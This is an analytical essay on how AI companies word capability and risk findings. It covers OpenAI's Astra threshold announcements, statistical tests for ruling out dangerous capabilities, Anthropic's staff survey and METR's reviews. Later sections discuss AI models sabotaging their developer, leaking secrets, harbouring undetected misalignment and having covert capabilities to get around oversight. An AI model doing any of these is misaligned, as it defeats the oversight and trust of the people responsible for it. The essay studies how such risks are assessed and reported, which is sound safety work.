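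Google stated its findings on AI research more directly. It found no significant acceleration of the whole process of AI research and development, and said that some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. "Significant" is vague, but readers learn what the model can and cannot do, which they would not learn from a statement that Google had or had not ruled out a threshold.

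### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" on 7 August 2026, when it announced that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High threshold.

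Alongside the announcement, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. For teams that had to stop work, "has reached" would have had much the same effect as "cannot rule out". OpenAI also restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and extended monitoring to training and evaluation.

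OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets. To rule out the threshold, a tester has to rule out both abilities. If the model had a 10% chance of having each ability, and the two were independent, it would have a 19% chance of having at least one. A threshold that can be met in more ways is harder to rule out, even if the model is no more capable.

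On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. By then the company had changed its wording. Its *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold", and the system card (OpenAI, 2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach that level.

So in August, "cannot rule out" described a model that OpenAI judged, less than a month later, to be over the threshold. Readers would therefore be wrong to treat the phrase as a polite way of describing a remote possibility, though one case cannot show that it usually means a high probability.

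The change of wording also showed readers that OpenAI had become much more certain. They would have had no way to tell if the company had kept writing "cannot rule out" after the evidence became clear. That sentence would still have been true, because nobody can rule out something that has happened.

OpenAI has also taken precautions at its lower threshold, High. In 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High biological capability. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes this as a "precautionary approach" to the risk that the agent could meaningfully help novices cause severe biological harm. Words like "precautionary" and "treat as" show that the company made a decision, so readers are less likely to mistake it for a test result, but these words don't show how strong the evidence was.

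Some newer tests have no threshold for concern. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms without guidance. The task represented several weeks of work in a well-equipped facility. OpenAI said it did not yet have "an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. Until it has one, OpenAI can use this test to report what the model did, but not to rule concerning uplift in or out.

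### The case for acting early

Good safeguards take time to build. Before it released Opus 4, Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections. It started preparing them anyway because it believed that coming models faced an "increasing risk" of reaching the threshold (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company said that acting early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. If it had waited for proof that a model was dangerous, millions of people might already have had access to the model.

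Astra shows why acting quickly matters. OpenAI restricted its use within days of seeing the results, before it had finished testing. If OpenAI's rule had required a firm finding, it might have kept using the model under weaker controls for several more weeks.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer also improves its incentives. If a company needs safeguards only when tests prove that a model is dangerous, it saves money by running weak tests. Requiring safeguards unless tests show that the model is safe gives the company a reason to run better tests, since weak ones would leave it paying for safeguards. This advantage disappears if the company can choose tests so hard that any model would fail them and appear safe, or if nobody outside the company checks its claim to have ruled out a danger.

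Unnecessary safeguards do have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would require extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. A biologist who studies vaccines may lose useful help because of a capability that the model doesn't have. But Anthropic aimed the measures narrowly at extended work on weapons and at jailbreaks that unlock it, not at every individual fact. The smaller a safeguard's drawbacks, the less likely the dangerous capability has to be for the safeguard to make sense.

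### When every model gets the same phrase

The phrase becomes less informative the more often companies use it. Suppose two of a company's ten models have reached a threshold. If the company says "cannot rule out" about four models, including those two, a reader should give each of the four a 50% chance of having reached it. If the company says it about all ten, the chance is 20%, the same as if it had said nothing.

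Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* says that tests of the model without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in the chemical and biological domain, which was also the result for the earlier Muse Spark. Meta used the same safeguards for both models and concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower". A reader cannot tell from the two verdicts alone whether the second model was barely or much more capable than the first.

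Meta could not rule out a level of risk, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that their models had reached a capability threshold. These statements are hard to compare despite their similar wording, because a capable model can pose little risk if few people want to misuse it.

Anthropic's safeguards have remained in place since Opus 4. Its February 2026 risk report, published nine months after Opus 4 came out, names Sonnet 4 as its most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, so every more capable model had stronger protections at that point. The report says that Claude Opus 4.6 has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge and that Sonnet 4 is noticeably weaker. Readers can't tell how much more dangerous Opus 4.6 is than Opus 4 from the fact alone that both have ASL-3 protections.

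Summaries combine the cases further. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, like the International AI Safety Report, covers several companies' "could not rule out" findings in one sentence. That sentence could describe both a model that narrowly failed a test and one that went far beyond the danger threshold.

Once a company has added the safeguards, it may also have less reason to run another expensive trial, since the result may not change what it does. Skipping the trial is a reasonable way to save money if the existing safeguards are sufficient however likely it is that the model is over the threshold. But it is a poor choice if a more capable model would need stronger safeguards, because the company could fail to notice when its models have gone from possibly over the threshold to far over it.

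None of this is a reason to demand proof before acting. A company can keep the low cut-off for safeguards and still report how close each model came to the threshold. The scores in the Opus 4 trial, for example, let readers distinguish a model at 90% of the threshold from one at 61%, even without a probability.

Results described in words can also help. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to use minimal, open-ended prompts to seek dangerous ideas from a version of the model without the usual restrictions. Turner quotes the verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This finding covers only one part of making a weapon and one way of prompting, but it identifies a specific weakness that testers can check for in the next model.

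OpenAI withheld the detailed findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful biological insights. That is a good reason to keep the experts' prompts and the model's answers secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold an overall score and its distance from a threshold. Knowing that a model achieved an uplift of 2.53 times doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

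## What tests must show before a capability is ruled out

A test can show that a model succeeds less often than some stated rate, but it can't show that the model lacks a capability entirely, because a model that has failed a thousand times might still succeed on the next attempt. A developer that says it has "ruled out" a capability therefore sounds more certain than any test can justify. If it says "We have ruled out a success rate above 1%" instead, outsiders can check the claim and work out how much testing it needs.

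### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and testers let it try n times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | 99% upper bound |
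|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

With 30 or more trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer as the 95% column. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail every trial in about one of every 18 ten-trial tests, so ten failures in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem.

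Running many trials takes little work when a computer can run and grade the task, but a great deal when the test involves people. In Anthropic's trial of AI help with biological weapons, each participant had two days to write a plan, so 300 participants would have needed 600 days of work.

Testers also need many more trials if the model succeeds even once. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%, they need 299 trials if it never succeeds, 473 if it succeeds once and 628 if it succeeds twice.

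The 95% means that testers who use this method will wrongly clear a model whose true success rate is at the bound 5% of the time. The probability that a particular model has the capability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose they start out 90% sure that a model can do a task 5% of the time, and 10% sure that it can't do it at all. After 59 failures, which put the 95% bound at 5%, they should still think there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability.

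### A formal test for absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a general test. The testers choose a safety threshold p₀ for the model's success rate, run n independent trials and count k successes. They may conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if a model with a rate of exactly p₀ would be unlikely to succeed k or fewer times. The table above covers the case where k is zero.

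The paper also calculates the test's power, the chance that it clears a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Power can be low. If the threshold is 1% and the testers run 299 trials, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of failing every trial. A developer with a safe model may therefore fail to rule out the capability. With only ten trials and the same threshold, no result could rule it out, because even a model with a true rate of 1% would fail all ten about 90% of the time.

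In a sequential test, the testers decide after each attempt whether to continue, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. They compare how probable the results so far would be at the threshold rate and at a lower rate they consider safe. Say the threshold is 10% and the safe rate is 2%. Each failure is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, times as probable at the safe rate as at the threshold, while each success is a fifth as probable. The testers multiply these ratios together as they go. If they clear the model once the product reaches 20, they will wrongly clear a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time. Reaching 20 takes 36 failures in a row, and each success along the way adds about 19 to the number of failures needed. The testers can also stop early without clearing the model if the product falls low enough.

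Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that when the capability is truly absent, this procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials and the same guarantees. But if the threshold is a 1% success rate, no procedure can rule out the capability with 95% confidence in fewer than 299 attempts, because a model at that threshold will fail 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

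Developers usually test for several dangers at once, which raises the chance of wrongly ruling one out. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and ten independent tests each allow a 5% chance of error, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will wrongly clear it. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests and a 1% threshold, the model must then fail 528 times in a row on each test to be cleared, instead of 299. The paper also covers a less strict correction named after the statistician Simes.

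Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little power to support their negative findings. They had to infer the thresholds from the policy claims that went with each evaluation, so a company could reply that it had a more lenient threshold in mind, but it would then have to say what that threshold was.

### Weak prompting and easy tasks

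The formula treats each trial as a fair sample of what a real user could get the model to do. Trials often aren't fair samples, because the result depends heavily on elicitation, which means using good instructions, tools and repeated attempts to get the model's best performance.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety claims, reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that Meta elicited a model so poorly on some cyberattack tests that the score on one set rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated it. More trials would not have fixed this. A thousand trials with a 5% success rate would have given an upper bound of about 6%, but only on the model's success rate under Meta's poor elicitation. Stein-Perlman adds that the model did not in fact have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though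 its evidence couldn't support it.

Allowing several attempts can have nearly as large an effect. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with multiple attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is more relevant for someone who can easily check the model's answers and keep the best one, and the lower score is more relevant for someone who would need a month in the laboratory to learn that an answer was wrong.

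Anthropic once planned to give its models ten tries at each research task and count one success as a pass, because it thought a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher. Stein-Perlman thinks this was right and criticizes the company for later allowing only one attempt. Even ten tries can miss a capability, since a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten 35% of the time.

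The trials must also be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 trials, but if the model always fails a task it has failed once, the repeat attempts add no evidence. The testers then effectively have 30 trials and a bound of 9.5%.

The tasks must also be hard enough to show a model's limits. In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for METR to set one, and it solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. From this and other evidence, METR judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit from testing alone. Models keep improving while testers build those tasks. By November, METR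 had published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Verdicts without a pass mark

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies rarely explain which results would have changed their minds. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why the scores put them on the cusp and not past it. OpenAI also judged that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and it did not define "sufficiently".

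Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but the company didn't give thresholds for those tests either. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests, usually without explaining what they meant or which tests its verdict depended on. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that one biology test was no longer valid for ruling anything out, but for its next models it simply reported scores below the threshold on that test.

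Fixing the pass mark before the test matters statistically, because the 5% error rate holds only if the testers would have counted a bad result as a failure. A company that decides whether a score is worrying only after seeing it can clear any model, and its error rate could be anything.

A company can describe some combination of results that would have led to the opposite verdict, even if, as it could fairly argue, no single test decides the matter and experts have to weigh many results together. Weighing many results makes it harder to publish one pass mark, but Stein-Perlman thinks describing such a combination "should be easy", unlike better elicitation, which costs money.

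Anthropic's February 2026 report partly did this. In one trial, experts with doctorates used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic would rule out the more advanced level of danger if the protocols contained at least 1.8 critical failures on average. They averaged 5.6, so readers can see that the model passed by a wide margin. On a creative biology test, the model scored more than four times as high as people with doctorates. Anthropic called this evidence weak and its link to any threshold "unclear", which is at least candid but leaves readers with an alarming score and no way to interpret it.

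### A score above the line

The same report describes a set of Anthropic's automated tests in which models attempt small versions of research projects its staff had done. The designer of the tests judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the tests did not rule out that equivalence.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model could not yet work at that level. This is consistent with the model's score, because passing a rule-out threshold doesn't show that a model has the capability. In the same way, a furniture mover must be able to lift 20 kilograms, but many people who can lift that much would be bad at the job. Once a model passes the threshold, the test can't settle the question, and the verdict has to come from other evidence.

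The narrow margin between the score of 0.613 and the threshold of 0.6 matters less than it seems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the test had 50 tasks and that scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average would be about 0.04, so Anthropic would have needed a score below about 0.53 to be 95% confident that the true average was below 0.6. A score of 0.59 would have counted as ruling out the capability under the company's rule, despite being statistically hardly different from 0.613. The threshold was also a judgment. If it had been set at 0.65, the same performance would have counted as ruling out the capability.

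The other tests didn't help much. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of a second set of research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show the upper limit of its ability. It solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems. Anthropic's plots of progress over time suggested a fairly steady pace, but the company had low confidence in them.

Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, but was still far from automating all of the company's AI research. It acknowledged that concrete tests were becoming less able to show that the model lacked this capability, and it relied mostly on asking its staff.

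### What sixteen colleagues believed

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, with better tools around it, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months "with over 50% probability". According to the report, none of them thought so.

All 16 could truthfully have answered no whether they believed the probability was 1% or 40%, so that result fits both cases equally well. If they all believed it was 40% and their judgment was good, about four in ten models with the same result would go on to replace an entry-level researcher. On the climate panel's scale, 40% is "about as likely as not". Unanimity doesn't make the event less probable if each person gives it a 40% chance.

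Sixteen is also a small number of answers. If the respondents had been a random sample of technical staff, the zero-success formula would give a 95% upper bound of 17%, so as many as one in six of their colleagues might have answered yes.

The staff's comments suggest that most had a figure below 40% in mind. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so the typical respondent felt about twice as productive. Replacing a junior researcher is also far from causing a catastrophe. But the only probability a reader can take from this is "below 50%".

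Anthropic had used a weaker rule for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model. It would rule out the capability if a majority of the surveyed staff thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority put the productivity gain below threefold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that even a quarter of the staff thinking the model could do the job would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. In a survey of 16 people, seven could have said yes without changing the result. Greenblatt still thought the model was very likely below the threshold, partly because it seemed continuous with earlier models and partly because of METR's tests. He advised lowering the share of yes answers needed to trigger concern, surveying only people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and building tests out of tasks that take a person that long.

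### METR's review in May

METR obtained the survey's questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who thought the chance was 1% had no way to say so. Based on this question alone, the evaluators thought the risk could be anywhere between 0% and 50%.

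The result also became unanimous only after Anthropic contacted five of the 16 people, who had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so any errors in the other direction stayed in the data.

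One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The company had counted the missing answer as a no, which METR's original review treated as a significant problem. The accurate result was that, after follow-up, 15 people gave less than a 50% chance and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and dropped the point from an updated version of the review.

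The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge a model's effect on their own work, a subject it had studied in controlled trials with software developers.

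Anthropic had reasoned that risk was very low because the model could not fully automate research. METR's more basic objection was that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example by running all the experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on different evidence. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science, and METR had its own test results. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and either a "<1% chance" option or a space to enter any percentage.

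METR's independence had limits. Anthropic could redact confidential information and could have vetoed publication of the review altogether, although it did neither.

### A factor of 1.97

By the second review, in November, the question had changed from whether a model could do a job to how fast research was moving. Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in July, a company-wide acceleration can meet the threshold even if no model can replace the staff. Progress has to become twice as fast as before, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling each researcher's productivity.

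In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

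"Not yet by a factor of 2" sets only an upper limit, so it covers an acceleration of 1.97 as well as one of 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The burden of proof had also shifted since 2025, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4, at 90% of the threshold in its uplift trial, was too close to be ruled out. An acceleration of 1.97 is 98.5% of 2. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and the new threshold depends on what causes the acceleration as well as its size. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had been important in sustaining the faster pace.

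In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to go off while the risk is still low. "Plausible" was also a careful choice of word, since Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

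In a companion study of the situation in October, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main statistical analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with more data, these results can't confirm or rule out a doubling. METR put AI's share of the increase at roughly 80%, a figure it called subjective.

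Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee on 4 December, and conceded that the redactions make them hard to verify.

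Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the same public evidence less cautiously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

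Deciding by forecast has an advantage, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is even harder to check than a test score. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it, so outsiders cannot tell what forecast would have kept it below the threshold.

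## Ratings such as "very low" and "low"

Tests of what a model can do measure only part of the risk. A developer also has to consider the safeguards and the model's behaviour, and it often sums up its overall assessment in a risk rating such as "low" or "very low". Anthropic has published several of these ratings since October 2025. In August 2026, it raised its rating for dangerous behaviour by its own models from "very low" to "low".

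### The ratings in order

In the October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Bowman and colleagues announced a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. In the full text, Anthropic (2025) called the same risk "not completely negligible" in one place and "not negligible" in another. The writers probably meant nothing by the variation, though "not negligible" is a slightly stronger warning than "not fully negligible". They also described several sabotage threats as having "similar but low" levels of risk and the overall risk as very low, which, taken literally, puts the overall risk below that of each of those threats.

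In February 2026, Anthropic rated four threats.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Only automated research was rated "very low" without the words "but not negligible", which makes it sound like the smallest of the four risks. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but decided in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Just after the table, Anthropic described the risk from each of these threats as "low".

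In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers learned that the risk had risen, but not by how much. If "very low" covers risks from one in a million to one in a thousand, the risk could have risen a hundredfold and still been "very low".

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally gave two ratings for alignment risk, "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low". Anyone who read only the original summary would have thought the risk was higher than the company had concluded.

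Fifty days later, on 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report that raised the rating to "low" after all. In a later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the change reflected "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Greater uncertainty is a sound reason to raise a rating, because the possibility of a much higher risk raises the average even if the best single guess hasn't changed. But Anthropic treated uncertainty differently in the two reports. In February, it stated its uncertainty about novel weapons alongside the rating, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it raised the rating itself because of uncertainty about misalignment. Readers can't tell whether these two "low" ratings mean the same thing. One could be a best guess with a wide range around it, and the other an average that already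 takes the range into account.

The subject of the rating also changed. In February, Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed sabotage that raises the risk of "future catastrophic outcomes". The August chapter covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It defines the threat more broadly, in terms of "future significantly harmful outcomes". A broader definition should raise the rating even if the models are no more dangerous, but it may have made no difference here because Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm.

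Most press coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, but The Next Web thought the chapter on chemical and biological weapons was more serious. Anthropic revised its February rating for the worse in that chapter because its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. It gave the February rating during that period, so the risk at the time was probably higher than readers of the February report thought. Readers who see only that a rating has gone up may assume that the danger has grown, when the company may have discovered that its earlier rating was too low.

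### Ratings without numbers

None of these ratings comes with a number. In October 2025, Anthropic explained that it did not understand the routes to harm well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". The February report gives the example of a 50% rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but that figure describes how much damage sabotage could do, not how likely sabotage is. In August, Anthropic stated all eight main claims of its misalignment argument in words.

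The likelihood tables used by US intelligence and the climate panel don't include "low" or "very low". The climate panel does use both terms, but to rate its confidence in a finding. Surveys of ordinary readers aren't a good guide to what Anthropic means by them. In the sea-level experiment, people put "the likelihood is low" at 18% on average, and Anthropic surely doesn't mean that its models have that high a chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

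The ratings put some risks in order, but many scales fit that order. On one invented scale, "very low" means less than 1 in 1,000 and "low" means less than 1 in 100. On another, "very low" means less than 1 in a million and "low" means less than 1 in 10,000. The wording of the ratings doesn't favour either scale, yet for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, "low" would allow up to 100,000 expected deaths on the first and up to 1,000 on the second.

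### Probability or expected harm?

"Risk" can mean the probability of a harm or the expected harm, and Anthropic's ratings have moved towards expected harm. The October 2025 rating reads like a probability, because it describes the risk of certain actions, which either happen or don't. But Anthropic also considered the size of the harm when it analysed nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. It felt least able to rule out a model harming the company by leaking its secrets, but noted that this pathway was also the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. A leak could therefore be the most probable of the nine and still add little expected harm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) likewise judges each pathway by the "expected catastrophic risk" it contributes.

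In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons above the risk from known ones. This would be surprising if the ratings were probabilities, since inventing a weapon is harder than copying one. It makes more sense if they describe expected harm. Suppose an attack with known weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill 10,000 people, while an attack with novel weapons has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill 100 million. The attack with known weapons is ten times as likely, but its expected harm is 10 deaths, compared with 10,000 for the novel weapons. The ratings could still be probabilities, because Anthropic had stronger safeguards against known weapons, which could have made those attacks less likely.

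Anthropic also argued in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low. Such a test compares expected benefits with expected harm, so probabilities alone would not be enough.

By August, the wording explicitly distinguished expected harm from probability. Two of the eight claims are that the "expected harm" from a kind of misalignment is low. Others are about probability, such as the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed.

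A "low" risk rating can describe either the probability of harm or the expected harm, and these two readings differ most for the worst outcomes. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth is a low probability by most standards, but its expected harm is about 800,000 deaths, which few people would call low.

"Low" is also harder to interpret when it describes an expected harm rather than a probability. A probability can't be higher than 100%, so a reader has some idea of what a low one is. To know whether an expected harm is low, the reader needs something to compare it with, such as the deaths from another technology or the risk from other AI companies. Anthropic's February summary table gives only one rating for each threat, which doesn't separate the risk the company adds from the industry-wide risk.

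### The August argument

In August, Anthropic set out its case on misalignment as a calculation in words. For a given kind of misalignment, the expected harm that remains is the product of three factors:

Remaining harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share left unmitigated

Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment and adds the results. The first is known misalignment, which is bad behaviour the company has already seen. The other two are kinds of severe misalignment it may have failed to notice: pervasive (affecting the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations) and context-dependent (appearing only in some).

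| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm "low" | Included in the same rating | "Likely" |

Two further claims cover harm by routes that Anthropic did not list and misalignment that someone engineers on purpose.

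This is much more informative than "low" alone, because a reader can see what each rating depends on. Known misalignment has already happened, so its low rating depends entirely on its causing little harm and on Anthropic being able to stop it. The rating for pervasive misalignment depends mostly on the claim that it probably doesn't exist.

The total is harder to judge, because if each of the argument's five parts were just under some upper limit for "low", they could add up to nearly five times that limit. Whether the total still counts as "low" depends on how wide the category is, and readers can't tell that from the words alone.

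### One branch in numbers

The row for pervasive misalignment is the easiest to put into numbers, because both of its ratings are about probability. The calculation below is an illustration, not Anthropic's estimate. "Somewhat likely" is not on either official scale, so the table uses "likely" instead. The calculation also assumes that the probability of mitigation equals the share of harm that mitigation removes.

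| | US intelligence scale | Climate panel scale |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment occurs ("very unlikely") | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Mitigation succeeds ("likely") | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Share left unmitigated | 20–45% | 0–34% |
| Share of the conditional harm that remains | 1–9% | 0–3.4% |

The conditional harm is the harm to expect if the misalignment exists and nobody stops it. On the US scale, the results range from 5% × 20% = 1% to 20% × 45% = 9%. "Somewhat likely" probably means less than "likely". If it can mean as little as 50%, the upper limits rise to 10% on the US scale and 5% on the climate scale.

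Expected deaths depend on both these percentages and the conditional harm, which has no rating. If a severely misaligned model were certain to kill 10 million people unless someone stopped it, the US scale would imply 100,000 to 900,000 expected deaths. If such a model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing that many, the range would be 100 to 900. The conditional harm could therefore affect the estimate far more than the choice between the two scales. A company could reasonably believe that its current models would fail at most attempts to cause a catastrophe, but readers could check the result only if the company stated that belief as a separate factor.

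Treating a probability of mitigation as the share of harm prevented can also be misleading, because safeguards may work better against small incidents than large ones. Suppose nine in ten incidents would kill 100 people and one in ten would kill 10,000. A safeguard that stops all the small incidents and none of the large ones succeeds 90% of the time but leaves 92% of the expected deaths.

The factors also depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which means they probably can't deliberately get around the company's oversight. If this is wrong, misalignment is more likely to have gone unnoticed and would be harder to stop.

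Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such capabilities. If it does, there is a 30% chance that it is misaligned, and 80% of the harm would get past the safeguards. If it doesn't, those figures are 2% and 20%. The average chance of misalignment is then 4.8%, and the average unmitigated share is 26%. Multiplying these averages gives 1.2% of the conditional harm. Calculating each case separately and adding the results, weighted by their probabilities, gives 2.8%, more than twice as much. Anthropic's more cautious wording for this row, "somewhat likely" where the other rows have "likely", may partly reflect the difficulty of stopping something that has already gone undetected.

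### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed these arguments several times. For the October 2025 report, it had an unredacted draft, written answers from Anthropic and interviews with key employees. METR agreed with the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but called the risk "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. This hardly mattered then, but ten months later the main change in Anthropic's rating was from one of these terms to the other.

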